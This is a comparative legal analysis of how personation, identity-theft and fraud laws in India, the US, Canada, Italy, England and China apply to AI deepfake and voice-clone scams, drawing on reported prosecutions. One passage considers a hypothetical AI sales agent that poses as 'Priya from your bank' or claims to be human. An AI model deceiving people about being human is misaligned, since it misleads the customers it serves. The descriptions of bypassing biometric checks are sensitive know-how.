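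Police registered the case under section 420 of the Penal Code, which covered cheating someone out of property, and sections 66C (identity theft) and 66D (cheating by personation) of the Information Technology Act, according to The South First's *AI-based deepfake fraud case* (2023). Section 420 carried up to seven years in prison and gave the accused no right to bail, while section 66D does give one, which is a practical reason to charge both. The facts closely fit cheating by personation, because the caller pretended to be a real person and so induced Radhakrishnan to part with money. The photographs and the old friendship persuaded him only because he thought he was talking to Kumar, which would answer a defence argument that they persuaded him more than the face did.

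Investigators traced the money to a trading company in Goa. Kerala Kaumudi (2024) attributes the fraud to a gambling ring there and names Kaushal Shah as the primary accused. Onmanorama's *Man incarcerated in Tihar Jail presented before Kozhikode CJM court* (2024) reports that police identified another of the four men arrested as the primary accused. Shah was already in a Delhi prison over a similar case, and the Kozhikode court was due to consider his bail application in January 2024.

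Later cases involve much larger sums. A 57-year-old woman in Bengaluru lost 37.5 million rupees, just over $400,000, after watching a deepfake video in which the spiritual leader Sadhguru endorsed a trading platform, according to the OECD's *Bengaluru Woman Defrauded of Rs 3.75 Crore by AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2025). Police in Ahmedabad say a ring turned photographs of real people into videos of them blinking to get past the face checks in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Gujarat Samachar's *Cyber Cell busts AI-driven deepfake loan fraud racket, three more masterminds arrested* (2026) reports that the accused allegedly made the clips with Google Gemini and Meta AI. Police say they then changed the victims' registered phone numbers and took out bank loans in their names. By May 2026 there were seven accused, one of them still at large, according to Lokmat Times' *Social media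 photos to fake loans*.

The Ahmedabad case may test whether deceiving software counts as cheating. Section 318 requires that a person be deceived, and although Indian law counts a company as a person, no human looked at the blinking videos. The prosecution has an easier argument about the banks, if an employee who approved a loan relied on the false identity. It could also use the Aadhaar Act 2016, which punishes changing someone's identity information by impersonation and does not mention deceiving anybody.

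People can commit personation by video call without AI. The Wire describes "digital arrests", in which callers posing as police officers keep a victim on a video call and demand money. One group, posing as narcotics officers from Mumbai, watched a businessman for three days. In another case, a couple sent six million rupees to fraudsters before killing themselves, and police in Karnataka arrested a man accused of receiving 610,000 rupees of it. An invented police officer is an imaginary person under section 319, and the Indian code also has an offence of personating a public servant.

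The accounts of these cases all stop at investigation, arrest or remand. They show which sections Indian police choose, but they don't yet report a judge explaining how personation applies to an AI-generated face or voice.

### Narrower impersonation offences

Other legislatures have made impersonation a crime without tying it to cheating, and have usually limited it in some other way.

| Offence | Must the person impersonated be real? | What must the offender intend or do? | Must a victim act on it? |
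|---|---|---|---|
| India, sections 319 and 66D | No | Obtain property, or induce an act likely to harm the person deceived | Yes |
| US federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 912 | No, but the role must be that of a federal official | Act as an official, or demand or obtain something | No, in the Justice Department's view |
| California, section 528.5 | Yes | Harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud | No |
| New York, section 190.25(1) | The wording says only "another" | Obtain a benefit, injure or defraud | No |
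| Canada, section 403 | Yes, living or dead | Gain an advantage or property, disadvantage someone, or evade justice | No |
| Italy, article 494 | No | Gain an advantage or cause harm, financial or not | Someone must be misled, but need not act |

The US federal offence protects confidence in the government more than it protects any victim. In *United States v. Barnow* (1915), the defendant had sold a set of presidential papers for ten dollars while claiming to be a government agent employed to sell them. No such job existed, and the trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that nobody can personate someone who never existed. The Supreme Court reversed, since otherwise an impostor could avoid conviction by inventing an office. It also held that the buyer need not have lost money. In 1943 the Court extended this holding to an impostor who obtained only information, even if it was worthless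 to the person who gave it.

Congress dropped the words "intent to defraud" from 18 U.S.C. § 912 in 1948. The Ninth Circuit's *False Impersonation of Federal Officer or Employee*, the model jury instruction for the western states, requires proof only that the defendant pretended to be a federal officer or employee and then either acted as one or demanded or obtained something of value. Prosecutions are nonetheless rare. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 912*, a federal enforcement data page, lists 21 prosecutions and 16 convictions in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year.

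California Legislature's *SB 1411* (2010) made it a crime to impersonate "another actual person" online "or by other electronic means", without consent and for a harmful purpose. According to WomensLaw's *Impersonation through Internet Web site or by other electronic means proscribed*, the impersonation must also be credible, meaning that somebody did believe, or reasonably would believe, that the defendant was the person impersonated. "Other electronic means" probably covers phone calls. A defendant could argue that it does not, because a 2022 bill, California Legislature's *AB1899*, would have added "an electronic communication device" to the list, and those words do not appear in the 2024 code.

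New York's offence has prompted the fullest argument about how far such laws should extend. Raphael Golb wanted museums to take more notice of his father's theory about who wrote the Dead Sea Scrolls. He opened email accounts in the names of other people in the field. Posing as Lawrence Schiffman, a professor at New York University, he sent Schiffman's students, colleagues and superiors emails that appeared to admit plagiarism. A jury convicted him of 14 counts of criminal impersonation, among other offences. In *People v Golb* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, noted that earlier cases had involved money or interference with government, unlike Golb's. It held that intending to injure somebody's reputation was enough, provided the defendant meant to do real harm and not just to embarrass.

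The court therefore upheld nine of the impersonation counts and threw out five. Four of those five concerned opening the accounts, which the judges thought harmless until Golb used them, and the fifth concerned an email that only asked a scholar for her opinion. Chief Judge Lippman dissented, arguing that the statute, read literally, covered almost any message sent under a false name to help or harm anybody, and that damage to reputation was a matter for civil courts.

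A federal appeals court accepted part of this criticism in 2017. It upheld the impersonation statute but overturned several convictions, because the jury had not been given the narrower definition and might have convicted Golb for causing annoyance. Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog's *Of Dead Sea Scrolls and Criminal Impersonation* describes one of the emails, in which a supposed Harvard scholar wrote that a colleague had "put his foot in his mouth again". The judges also narrowed the forgery statute, under which Golb had been convicted for the same emails, to require an intention to injure, reasoning that it would otherwise punish people who use pen names and whistleblowers who hide their identities. They gave less weight to Golb's defence of parody, which "depends on somebody getting the joke". That defence would be no stronger for a cloned voice made to fool everyone who hears it.

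Canada's offence is among the most severe, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Section 403 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2010) makes it a crime to fraudulently personate "another person, living or dead", with any of four intentions. One is to cause disadvantage to the person impersonated, which covers much of what Golb did without a dispute over the meaning of "injure". Personation includes using someone's identity information as if it were one's own, alone or combined with other people's details, and the Code's definition of identity information includes a voice print. The offence can therefore cover an identity that blends a real person's details with invented ones, but not a wholly invented identity.

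Article 494 of the Italian code covers invented people because it punishes anyone who misleads another by adopting a false name or status, or by taking a real person's place. Poliziamoderna's *In Nome della Legge* reports a 2006 ruling against a man who sought strangers' friendship by writing to them under a false name and pretending to be a woman who had suffered sexual violence. Alessandro Tedeschi Toschi's *Il reato di sostituzione di persona online di fronte a socialbot* collects later rulings in which Italy's highest court applied the article to social media profiles with a stolen photograph and an invented nickname, and even to one that used a caricature. The maximum sentence is only one year, and in 2020 the court let one offender go unpunished because it considered a single fake profile too minor, although he had also harassed the victim.

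### Playing someone else's voice

It is unlikely to matter that a fraudster who plays a cloned recording never says "I am" in their own voice. *False Personation*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for federal prosecutors, treats spoken claims, false badges and conduct alone as ways of impersonating an official, and cites defendants who pretended to be immigration officers simply by asking people about their passports. In *Sentenza 681/2021* (2021), the Tribunale di Trieste, an Italian court, similarly described the offence as behaving in a way that makes oneself appear to be somebody else.

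A voice alone was enough for personation more than a century ago. In *Lamar v. United States* (1916), the defendant had pretended over the telephone to be a congressman, A. Mitchell Palmer, in a scheme to defraud J.P. Morgan & Company. The court held that the personation took effect where the listener was. A clone of Palmer's voice would have made the impersonation more convincing but not different in kind.

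The closeness of the clone therefore matters less here than under a law that depends on whose voice a recording contains. Tang and Groh's blended voices, which only some listeners recognised, pose little difficulty if the caller also claims to be the person. If a poor imitation fails to deceive, an Indian prosecutor would have to charge an attempt.

The cloned voice in test case 1 is therefore personation in India, New York, California, Canada and Italy. US federal law covers it only if the voice is supposed to be a federal official's. In England, prosecutors would have to charge fraud or, if the clip was saved, forgery.

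Recordings that the fraudster presents as someone else's words are harder to classify. Sanchez posed both as the streamer N3ON and as N3ON's representative. A fake representative who says "here is N3ON agreeing to take part" has lied about what N3ON said but has not claimed to be N3ON. New York's next subdivision, quoted in Casemine's *N.Y. Penal Law § 190.25*, covers pretending to represent a person or organisation. In India the invented representative would be an imaginary person. In California and Canada the prosecution would have to show that the defendant had pretended to be N3ON at some other point, as Sanchez had.

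The Sadhguru video raises the same difficulty. The victim presumably thought only that Sadhguru had recommended the platform, not that she was dealing with him. Section 319 also covers representing that "any other person" is someone they are not, which would fit an actor whose face was replaced with Sadhguru's. If software generated the whole figure, there may be no other person whose identity the fraudsters misrepresented. An Indian court might well regard that as a technicality, and the ordinary cheating offence covers the loss in any case.

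Test case 3 splits the same way it did under forgery law. Whoever sends a message like the fake Biden call pretends to be Biden. Canada's offence applies if the sender acted fraudulently and meant to disadvantage Biden or the voters, and New York's applies if the sender meant to do someone real harm. The US federal offence fits less well, because section 912 requires the impostor to act as an official or obtain something, and urging people not to vote is not one of a president's official duties.

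California's test is whether people would believe the defendant was the person impersonated. That seems to exclude the distributor of the supposedly leaked Sadiq Khan recording, who did not claim to be Khan. The Canadian offence has the same weakness, since nobody used Khan's voice as if it were their own.

Indian law does not clearly cover either recording, because any damage to Biden's or Khan's reputation was not harm to the deceived listeners. A voter who stays at home loses a vote, which is not obviously harm in body, mind, reputation or property. The prosecution might argue that a listener who joined a riot because of the Khan recording risked injury, but it would have to show that the maker intended to induce listeners to riot.

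### Invented people and software that claims to be human

Anna, whose voice notes fall outside English forgery law under *More*, counts as an imaginary person under section 319, so a fraudster who uses her to persuade a victim to send her money commits cheating by personation in India. Italian law treats her false name in the same way. Section 319 does not cover people who use pseudonyms honestly, because they cheat nobody. The Californian and Canadian offences do not apply to Anna. It is uncertain whether "another" in New York's offence includes an invented person. The impersonation counts against Golb concerned real scholars, although he had also used invented names, including "Peter Kaufman" and "Jerome Cooper".

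The generated passport in test case 2 also shows an imaginary person, which India's wording on personation covers, but the definition of cheating presents two obstacles. The bank is a legal person, but it is unsettled whether someone can deceive it through software alone. Opening an account must also harm the bank or involve handing over property, and the harm may not arise until the customer uses the account for something else. Italy's article requires someone to be misled, which is doubtful if no employee sees the image. New York's offence does not require anyone to be deceived, but the prosecution would have to persuade a court that a customer can impersonate "another" who does not exist.

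Suppose an AI sales agent introduces itself as "Priya from your bank". Section 319 could apply to whoever is responsible for the pretence, even though Priya is imaginary. An agent that gives no name but answers "yes, I'm a real person" has only claimed a characteristic, like the man who says he is in the Civil Service. Section 319 refers to "the individual personated", and a bare claim to be human does not identify one. A prosecutor could reply that an agent with a consistent voice and manner has presented an individual, even without a name. The Indian courts would have to choose between these readings, and their usual preference for the narrower one favours the defence. If the lie leads a customer to lose money, the ordinary offence of cheating still applies.

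California and Canada exclude both versions because they require the person impersonated to be real. Section 912 covers an agent that claims to be a federal employee, whether or not it names a specific one. *Barnow* does not support covering a bare claim to be human, because the statute in that case concerned pretending to hold a government job.

Tedeschi Toschi makes the broadest case for applying an existing offence. He considers programs that run social media accounts while passing as people, and argues that article 494 protects public trust in who or what is behind a profile, so a generated portrait and an invented name are enough for the offence. He treats the program as a tool and the person who controls it as the offender. That is easier to accept for a bot following a script than for an agent that generates its own wording, because the agent's operator may not know what it wrote.

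His argument is also stronger when a profile has a name. Article 494 lists a false name, a false status and a quality to which the law attaches legal effects, and being human fits only the last two, with some strain. He concedes that bots that only inflate a video's view count appear to fall outside the article, because they show nobody an identity. He still contends that they mislead the public about how many people are interested, but that is a deception about numbers, and it would be personation only if a court stretched the word well beyond its ordinary meaning.

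## Identity theft: whether a real person's identifying data was used

Identity theft involves misusing a real person's identifying data, whereas personation in India and Italy does not require a real person. Identity theft is otherwise broader. In the United States and Canada, people can commit it by holding or passing on the data before anyone has lied, and the prosecution need not prove that anyone was deceived. England and Wales have no identity-theft offence.

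### The two American offences

The main federal offence is section 1028(a)(7) of title 18, which Congress enacted in 1998 through *Public Law 105-318*. The current wording is in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with identification documents*. It is a crime to knowingly transfer, possess or use "a means of identification of another person" without lawful authority, if this is done with intent to commit a federal crime or state felony, or in connection with one. Congress added possession in 2004. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fifteen if the offender obtains $1,000 or more in a year as a result.

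A person can commit identity theft without stealing anything. Names are public, and a fraudster can copy a streamer's voice from a public broadcast.

Also in 2004, Congress created aggravated identity theft, which is in the U.S. Code's *§ 1028A* (2024). It punishes the same three acts when a person commits them "during and in relation to" a felony on a list that includes wire, mail and bank fraud, theft of public money, and passport and immigration offences. The offence adds a fixed two years to the sentence for the felony. The judge cannot substitute probation, let the two terms run at the same time, or shorten the felony sentence to compensate. Because most of the listed felonies have no minimum sentence, the extra count gives prosecutors strong leverage in plea negotiations.

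### Whether a cloned voice is a means of identification

A means of identification is "any name or number" that could identify a specific individual, "alone or in conjunction with any other information". The listed examples include names, Social Security and passport numbers, and "unique biometric data", which covers fingerprints, voice prints, retina and iris images, and any "other unique physical representation". Legislators added voice prints to the list in 1998 with voice recognition in mind rather than voice imitation.

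A voice print is a measurement of a voice. Lawrence Kersta, an engineer at Bell Labs, popularised the term in 1962 for charts of the frequencies in a person's speech, which he believed were as distinctive as fingerprints. By 1998 it also meant the stored templates that some telephone systems compared with a caller's speech. A clip in which N3ON seems to agree to a deal is neither a chart nor a template. A defence lawyer could also argue that the clip is not a name or number, that it is not N3ON's because he never spoke the words, and that it is hardly unique, since Tang and Groh's listeners often failed to match voice clones to their speakers.

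The prosecution can answer the point about names and numbers fairly easily. An iris image is not a name or number in ordinary speech, so the statute's list must extend the opening words. On ownership, the prosecution could cite United States v. Blixt (2008), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that forging a signature uses the other person's name, and therefore a means of identification, even though that person never wrote the signature. The comparison is imperfect because a signature spells out a name and a voice does not.

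Another argument is that the fraudster uses N3ON's voice print to generate the clip, whether or not the clip is itself a voice print. In many cloning systems, a network originally trained to tell speakers apart produces a numerical description of the voice that closely resembles a voice-recognition template. The difficulty is showing that the fraudster knew this, because a customer of a commercial cloning service uploads a recording and never sees the description, which stays on the company's servers. A court would have to accept that someone who asks software to copy a voice knows, in substance, that it will measure the voice first.

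Civil courts readily accept that a voice identifies its owner. In Midler v. Ford Motor Co. (1988), a case about an advertisement that used an imitator of the singer Bette Midler, the same appeals court called a voice "as distinctive and personal as a face". Judges in civil cases can develop the law by analogy, but in a criminal case they have to decide whether Congress's definition covers the facts. American appeal courts do not appear to have ruled on cloned voices under section 1028(d)(7).

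Faces raise the same question, but automated face checks make identity theft easier to prove. A bank's check turns the customer's face into a template and compares it with a photograph. A deepfake that passes has reproduced the measurements by which the bank identifies that customer, which is close to using the customer's biometric data even on the narrow reading. Forgery and cheating, by contrast, are harder to prove when only a machine checks the deepfake.

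In most frauds the argument about voices will not matter, because the offender also uses the name of the person impersonated, and names are the first item on the list. It matters in test case 1, where the caller says "Mum, it's me, I've had an accident" and deceives the mother with the cloned voice alone, using no name or number. If the software also makes the son's phone number appear on the mother's screen, the prosecution can rely on another item, "telecommunication identifying information". Otherwise it must persuade the court that the voice is enough. I think the broad reading is slightly better, because the definition depends on whether the data could identify someone and the mother has just identified her son by the voice, but the rule of lenity makes the outcome uncertain.

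### Real, invented and blended people

The data must also belong to "another person", and the accused must know this. In 2000, Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican citizen, gave his American employer a false name and invented numbers. In 2006 he switched to counterfeit cards in his real name, with Social Security and alien registration numbers that belonged to other people. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated identity theft for using the second set. He argued that they could not prove he knew the numbers belonged to real people.

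In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew the identification belonged to a real person. Justice Breyer relied on ordinary grammar. If we say a child knowingly takes a toy that belongs to a sibling, we assume the child knows whose toy it is. The government pointed to the terrorism version of the offence, which also covers "a false identification document". It argued that anyone using an unlawful identity must be using either a real person's or a false one, so requiring knowledge would make the extra words pointless. Breyer replied that somebody can recite a made-up number without showing any document, and that the number may or may not belong to a real person.

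The government also warned that many defendants neither know nor care whether their papers are stolen or counterfeit. The Court accepted that proof would sometimes be difficult, but thought it would be easy in the classic cases, such as using someone's details to get into their bank account. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result, objected that under the government's reading two extra years in prison could depend on chance. The United States has issued more than 450 million Social Security numbers out of fewer than a billion possible numbers, so one typed at random may well belong to someone.

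Test case 2 falls outside both American offences because the face, name and number on the generated passport are all invented. Even if the number matches a real passport, the customer lacks the knowledge the offences require. The exception is the terrorism version, which requires only a false document. Otherwise prosecutors would have to use the provisions on false identification documents, as they did against OnlyFake's founder.

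The knowledge requirement also protects some people who use real voices. Suppose a fraudster picks "Warm Male 3" from a cloning service's library, believing the voice is entirely artificial, but the company made it from recordings of an actor. The fraudster has not knowingly used another person's voice, even if the actor's friends would recognise it.

The outcome for a blended identity depends on which detail is real. A real Social Security number is a means of identification even when it appears with an invented name and a generated face, because it can identify its holder on its own. A name usually cannot identify someone on its own. In United States v. Mitchell (2008), the defendant had used a fake driving licence in the name of Marcus Jackson. Real people had that name, but none of them matched the other details on the licence closely enough. A federal appeals court overturned the aggravated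 identity theft conviction because the licence did not identify a specific individual. Adding a generated face to a common name would make such a match even less likely.

The prosecution must then prove that the accused knew the data belonged to a real person. Fraudsters who build blended identities often choose children's Social Security numbers because the numbers are genuine and have no credit history, and evidence of that choice would prove knowledge. Evidence that the accused tested the identity can also be enough. In United States v. Gomez-Castro (2010), another appeals court held that a jury could infer knowledge from a defendant's repeated success in using an identity with government agencies, since few people would risk official scrutiny with a number they thought was invented. A jury could infer the same about someone who runs numbers through a bank's checks until one passes, but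 the inference is much weaker for someone who tells software to fill in a form and never looks at what it entered.

### Misuse at the crux of the crime

A second Supreme Court decision narrows what counts as a link between the data and the felony. David Dubin helped run a psychology company that overstated an employee's qualifications when it billed for testing under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because the $338 claim included the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors charged him with aggravated identity theft as well as healthcare fraud.

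In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the government argued that using a person's data to help a fraud in any way was enough for identity theft. Justice Sotomayor observed that a lawyer who rounds 2.9 hours up to 3 and bills the client by name would then be an identity thief. The Court held that the misuse of the data must be "at the crux of what makes the underlying offense criminal". In a fraud, that usually means that the deception is about who was involved, not how or when somebody provided a service. An ambulance company that exaggerates its mileage lies about how far it drove a patient, while a pharmacist who opens a bank account in a patient's name lies about who the customer is.

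Justice Gorsuch agreed that Dubin should win but thought that no court could reliably say where the crux of a fraud lies, and that the statute was too vague to enforce. The crux test is still easy to apply to test case 1, because the victim pays on the strength of a lie about who is speaking and there would be no fraud without that lie.

Fake endorsements are harder to classify. The woman in Bengaluru invested in a trading platform after watching a fake Sadhguru recommend it. She was deceived about who had recommended it, but she lost her money because the platform was a sham. An American prosecutor would argue that she trusted the platform because of Sadhguru's face. The defence would answer that the fraud lay in the false investment and that the face was advertising. *Dubin* helps the defence, because the Court said that the data must do more than cause the fraud to succeed.

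### The Sanchez case

Prosecutors used the aggravated identity theft offence against a cloned voice in the case of David Anthony Sanchez, whose fraud on the organisers of a cryptocurrency project is the model for test case 1. Sanchez pleaded guilty in the Southern District of Florida to that offence and to money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had turned much of the cryptocurrency he obtained into dollars through transactions designed to hide where it came from. In November 2026 Judge Melissa Damian sentenced him to 47 months in prison, of which two years must be the fixed term for identity theft and the other 23 months the term for laundering.

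Money laundering is not among the felonies listed in section 1028A, so the identity-theft count must have rested on another crime, almost certainly wire fraud. The statute requires a "felony violation" but not a separate conviction for it, so prosecutors could drop or omit the fraud charge and still seek the two-year term.

The facts clearly satisfy the other elements. Sanchez knew that N3ON was a real person, and the organisers paid because they thought N3ON had agreed to take part. But the department's announcement describes the false accounts, the agreements signed in N3ON's identity and the voice recording together, without linking the identity-theft count to any one of them. The accounts and agreements would have supported the count even without the cloned voice. Sanchez's conviction is good evidence that prosecutors can use identity theft against frauds involving cloned voices. Like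 Nazarenko's plea, it doesn't settle whether a voice alone is a means of identification, because no judge had to decide that.

### North Korean workers with American identities

The offence has been more important in cases where offenders use AI alongside conventional stolen data. North Korea earns foreign currency by placing IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under other people's names. The companies send work laptops to US addresses, where accomplices keep them running in "laptop farms" so that workers logging in from abroad appear to be in the country.

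Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, supplied the identities through Upworksell.com, a website he ran where overseas workers could buy or rent them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme* (2025). He managed as many as 871 identities, and his customers obtained work at 40 American companies. Some of their pay was reported to the tax and Social Security authorities as the income of the people whose identities they were using. Didenko pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft, and a judge sentenced him to 60 months, according to the Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

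Didenko's customers deceived employers about whom they had hired, so they are not comparable to Dubin, even though they did real work and he billed for a service that somebody had actually provided. Consent is a more difficult issue because Upworksell offered "borrowed" identities as well as stolen ones, and a person who rents out their own name has arguably given permission. The Supreme Court noted in *Dubin* that the government had taken inconsistent positions on whether permission to use a name in a crime counts as "lawful authority", and it left the question undecided.

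Neither announcement about Didenko mentions AI. The link to AI comes from other investigations. Mascellino (2026), *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, describes one in which the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in job interviews. Using AI makes little difference to the identity-theft charge. An applicant who gives a real American's name and Social Security number has used two means of identification, whether the face on the video call is that American's, the applicant's own or a generated one. If the name and number are invented too, the charge does not apply, however convincing the interview.

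Prosecutions of this kind are continuing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* concerns two men whose operation used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans and brought in more than $5 million. In October 2026 authorities arrested two more Americans and seized 187 devices in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown* (2026).

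### India and Canada

Section 66C of India's Information Technology Act punishes anyone who fraudulently or dishonestly uses "the electronic signature, password or any other unique identification feature" of another person, with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees. The prosecution need not connect the misuse to a second crime, but possessing the data is not enough.

The Act does not define "unique identification feature". Courts often read general words at the end of a list in the light of the specific ones before them, and the specific ones here, electronic signatures and passwords, are things people use to prove who they are to a computer system. On that reading, section 66C covers the Ahmedabad ring's blinking videos, because Aadhaar uses the holder's face as a credential. It would not obviously cover the Kozhikode call, where the caller showed Venu Kumar's face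 to an old friend. The police cited section 66C there anyway, as Delhi police did over the Rashmika Mandanna video. They evidently treat a recognisable face as a unique feature. That is a reasonable reading of the ordinary words, but it is only the police's view.

Section 66C also leaves open the question in *Flores-Figueroa*, which was whether the offender must know that the data belongs to a real person. The section does not include the word "knowingly", and under Indian law a person acts dishonestly by intending a wrongful gain or loss, whoever owns the data. Someone who invents an Aadhaar number to obtain a loan and happens to match a real one might therefore be guilty in India but not of the American offences. The defence would argue that courts presume a guilty mind for every part of an offence unless the legislature has excluded it. Section 66C does not apply in test case 2 because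 the customer has not used anyone else's identification feature.

Canada's definition is the most helpful to a prosecutor in a voice-cloning case. Section 402.1 of the Criminal Code covers information "of a type that is commonly used" to identify, or to purport to identify, an individual, and it expressly includes biological and physiological information. The section lists voice prints, but its general words do not require a name, a number or anything unique. People commonly identify one another by voice, so the prosecution in test case 1 could rely on those words without calling the clip a voice print.

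Section 402.2 then creates two offences, each with a maximum sentence of five years. One is obtaining or possessing another person's identity information with intent to use it in a serious offence involving fraud, deceit or falsehood. A fraudster who has collected recordings of a voice to clone for a scam may commit this offence before generating any audio. The other is passing the information on, or offering to sell it, while knowing that somebody will use it in such an offence or being reckless about whether they will. Recklessness would cover a seller of cloned voices who suspects that customers are using them in such offences but keeps selling, whereas an American prosecutor would have to use an offence based on knowledge and intent. Both offences require the information to be another person's, so the words "purport to identify" do not extend them to the invented passport holder of test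 case 2.

### Convictions in China

Chinese courts have dealt with people fooling face checks since before generative AI became widely available. In a case from Quzhou, in Zhejiang province, a group bought strangers' identity details and photographs and from 2018 used software to turn the photographs into moving three-dimensional heads. The heads passed the face check of the payment service Alipay, which let the group open accounts in the strangers' names and collect Alipay's rewards for new users. The court convicted them of infringing citizens' personal information under article 253-1 of the Criminal Law.

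That article punishes people who sell or provide personal information, or obtain it illegally, with up to three years in prison, or seven in especially serious cases. It does not list using the information as an offence. The Quzhou defendants were therefore guilty because of how they got the photographs, and the animated heads were evidence of their purpose. In 2021, Shanghai prosecutors instead charged two people with invoice fraud, accusing them of animating bought photographs to pass a tax authority's face check and issue about 500 million yuan in false invoices.

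China has gone further than the United States in treating a face as protected data. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court published the conviction of Li Kaixiang as a guiding case, which lower courts should follow in similar cases. Li had disguised a program that stole photographs as an app for rating people's looks. The case establishes that facial information, including information generated with face-recognition technology, is personal information under article 253-1 if it can identify a particular person, even without a template or document number.

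The offence is limited mainly by volume. It requires serious circumstances, which under a 2017 judicial interpretation normally means hundreds or thousands of records, or fifty of the most sensitive kinds, although illegal earnings of 5,000 yuan can also be enough. A fraudster who clones one relative's voice from a public video, as in test case 1, has probably not obtained enough information to commit this offence, and Chinese prosecutors would charge fraud instead. The offence does not cover test case 2, because the passport holder is invented and has no personal information to infringe. Article 280-1 makes it a separate offence to use forged identity documents where the state requires identification, but the maximum penalty is a short period of detention.

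## Fraud: the offence that covers most cases with a money motive

To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that the defendant dishonestly lied and meant to profit from the lie or to make someone else lose by it. They rarely have to settle the questions that make forgery, personation and identity theft difficult, such as whether a voice note is a document, whether the person imitated exists, or whether a face is a means of identification. How the defendant produced the lie matters only as evidence.

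The *Fraud Act 2006* made fraud a single offence in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of ten years. It replaced older offences that required the prosecution to prove that someone had believed the lie and acted on it.

### False representations

Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation and intending, by making it, to gain something, cause loss to another or expose another to a risk of loss. The representation can be express or implied. In test case 1, a fraudster who plays a cloned voice saying "Mum, it's me" makes an express representation about who is speaking. If the voice only asks for money, its sound implies the same thing. It makes no difference to fraud whether the fraudster plays a saved file or speaks through voice-conversion software, although that could decide a forgery case.

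The crime is complete when the fraudster speaks. A UK government memorandum on the Act (2022) notes that no gain or loss need follow, so the fraudster is guilty even if the mother hangs up. Lim (2024), in *Demystifying Generative AI, Synthetic Content and Fraud*, mentions an unsuccessful attempt to trick the advertising group WPP with a clone of its chief executive's voice. In England that would be fraud, not just attempted fraud. According to the Home Office's official notes to the statute, *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), a person who misuses a credit card is likewise guilty whether or not the shopkeeper is fooled. The prosecution therefore need not show that a cloned voice was good enough to be mistaken for the real one.

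The defendant must know that the representation is untrue or misleading, or that it might be. Suppose a gang pays a man to play recordings to a list of phone numbers without telling him where the voices come from. If he realises that the voices may be fake, he knows enough for section 2. The prosecution must also prove that he was dishonest. Jurors decide what the defendant knew or believed about the facts, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. It is therefore no defence for the caller to say that everyone in the call centre thought it was normal. The Home Office notes describe an earlier two-stage test, which the courts have since abandoned.

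The requirement of dishonesty also protects some people who use voice clones. A woman who can no longer speak might ask her daughter to pay her bills by using a clone of her voice to pass the bank's voice check. The daughter knows the representation is false, but a jury would probably not find her dishonest.

Under section 2(5), a representation counts if someone submits it to a system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The Law Commission had thought this provision unnecessary. According to the Home Office notes, the government included it because it was doubtful whether anyone could make a representation to software. The notes give the example of typing a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. Lim recounts how the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank in 2023 by playing a cloned voice to its phone system. Cox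 was testing the system and was not dishonest. A thief who did the same with a customer's voice would commit fraud as soon as the system received the sound, though forgery law is less certain on this point.

In 2026 a court in Changsha, China, jailed a university student surnamed Wu for using AI-generated face videos to steal more than 50,000 yuan from other people's bank cards, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*.

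### Wire fraud in the United States

American federal prosecutors use wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, in much the same way. The offence covers anyone who devises a scheme to defraud, or to obtain money or property by false pretences, and sends a communication across state or national borders to carry it out. Phone calls and internet messages usually qualify. The scheme need not succeed. The maximum sentence is twenty years, or thirty if the fraud affects a financial institution. Each transmission can be a separate count, so fifteen online transfers by one victim may support fifteen counts.

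Prosecutors must prove an intent to defraud, and a sincere belief that the statement was true is a defence. Several federal appeals courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as proof of that intent, so the man who plays the recordings is in nearly the same position as he would be in England. The lie must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision it was aimed at, and a lie about who is asking for money easily meets that test.

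The wire fraud statute has no equivalent of section 2(5), but because the crime is the scheme itself, prosecutors can present the company that owns the software as the intended victim. If that company is a bank, they can also charge bank fraud, which covers schemes to obtain a bank's money or property by false pretences.

A person can be guilty of fraud even if the victim gets something of value in return. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), a contractor won work on two Philadelphia landmarks by falsely promising to buy paint supplies from a disadvantaged business. He argued that the state had received the repairs it paid for. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had used a material lie to obtain money.

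The ruling is useful against fake endorsements. Jones and Watkinson's *Deepfakes and fraud* describes advertisements that used deepfakes of people including Piers Morgan and Oprah Winfrey to promote an American influencer's self-help course. Anyone who knowingly sells a course through a fake endorsement can commit wire fraud even if the course is worth its price, as long as the endorsement mattered to buyers. It would also be fraud in England, because the seller intends to gain by a false representation. Identity theft is harder to prove on these facts because of *Dubin*.

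### Suppliers of tools and recordings

The person who tells the lie often buys the clip, fake passport or software from someone else. Sections 6 to 8 of the Fraud Act cover these suppliers and apply before anyone has told a lie. Possessing an article for use in fraud carries up to five years in prison under section 6. Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply one carries up to ten years under section 7. Section 8 extends "article" to "any program or data held in electronic form".

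A saved voice clip, a voice model trained on one person's recordings and a generated passport image are therefore all articles, so the prosecution need not argue about whether an image file is a document. The Home Office notes cite templates for producing blank utility bills as an example of data that people could use in fraud, and OnlyFake's passport and driving licence templates were much the same.

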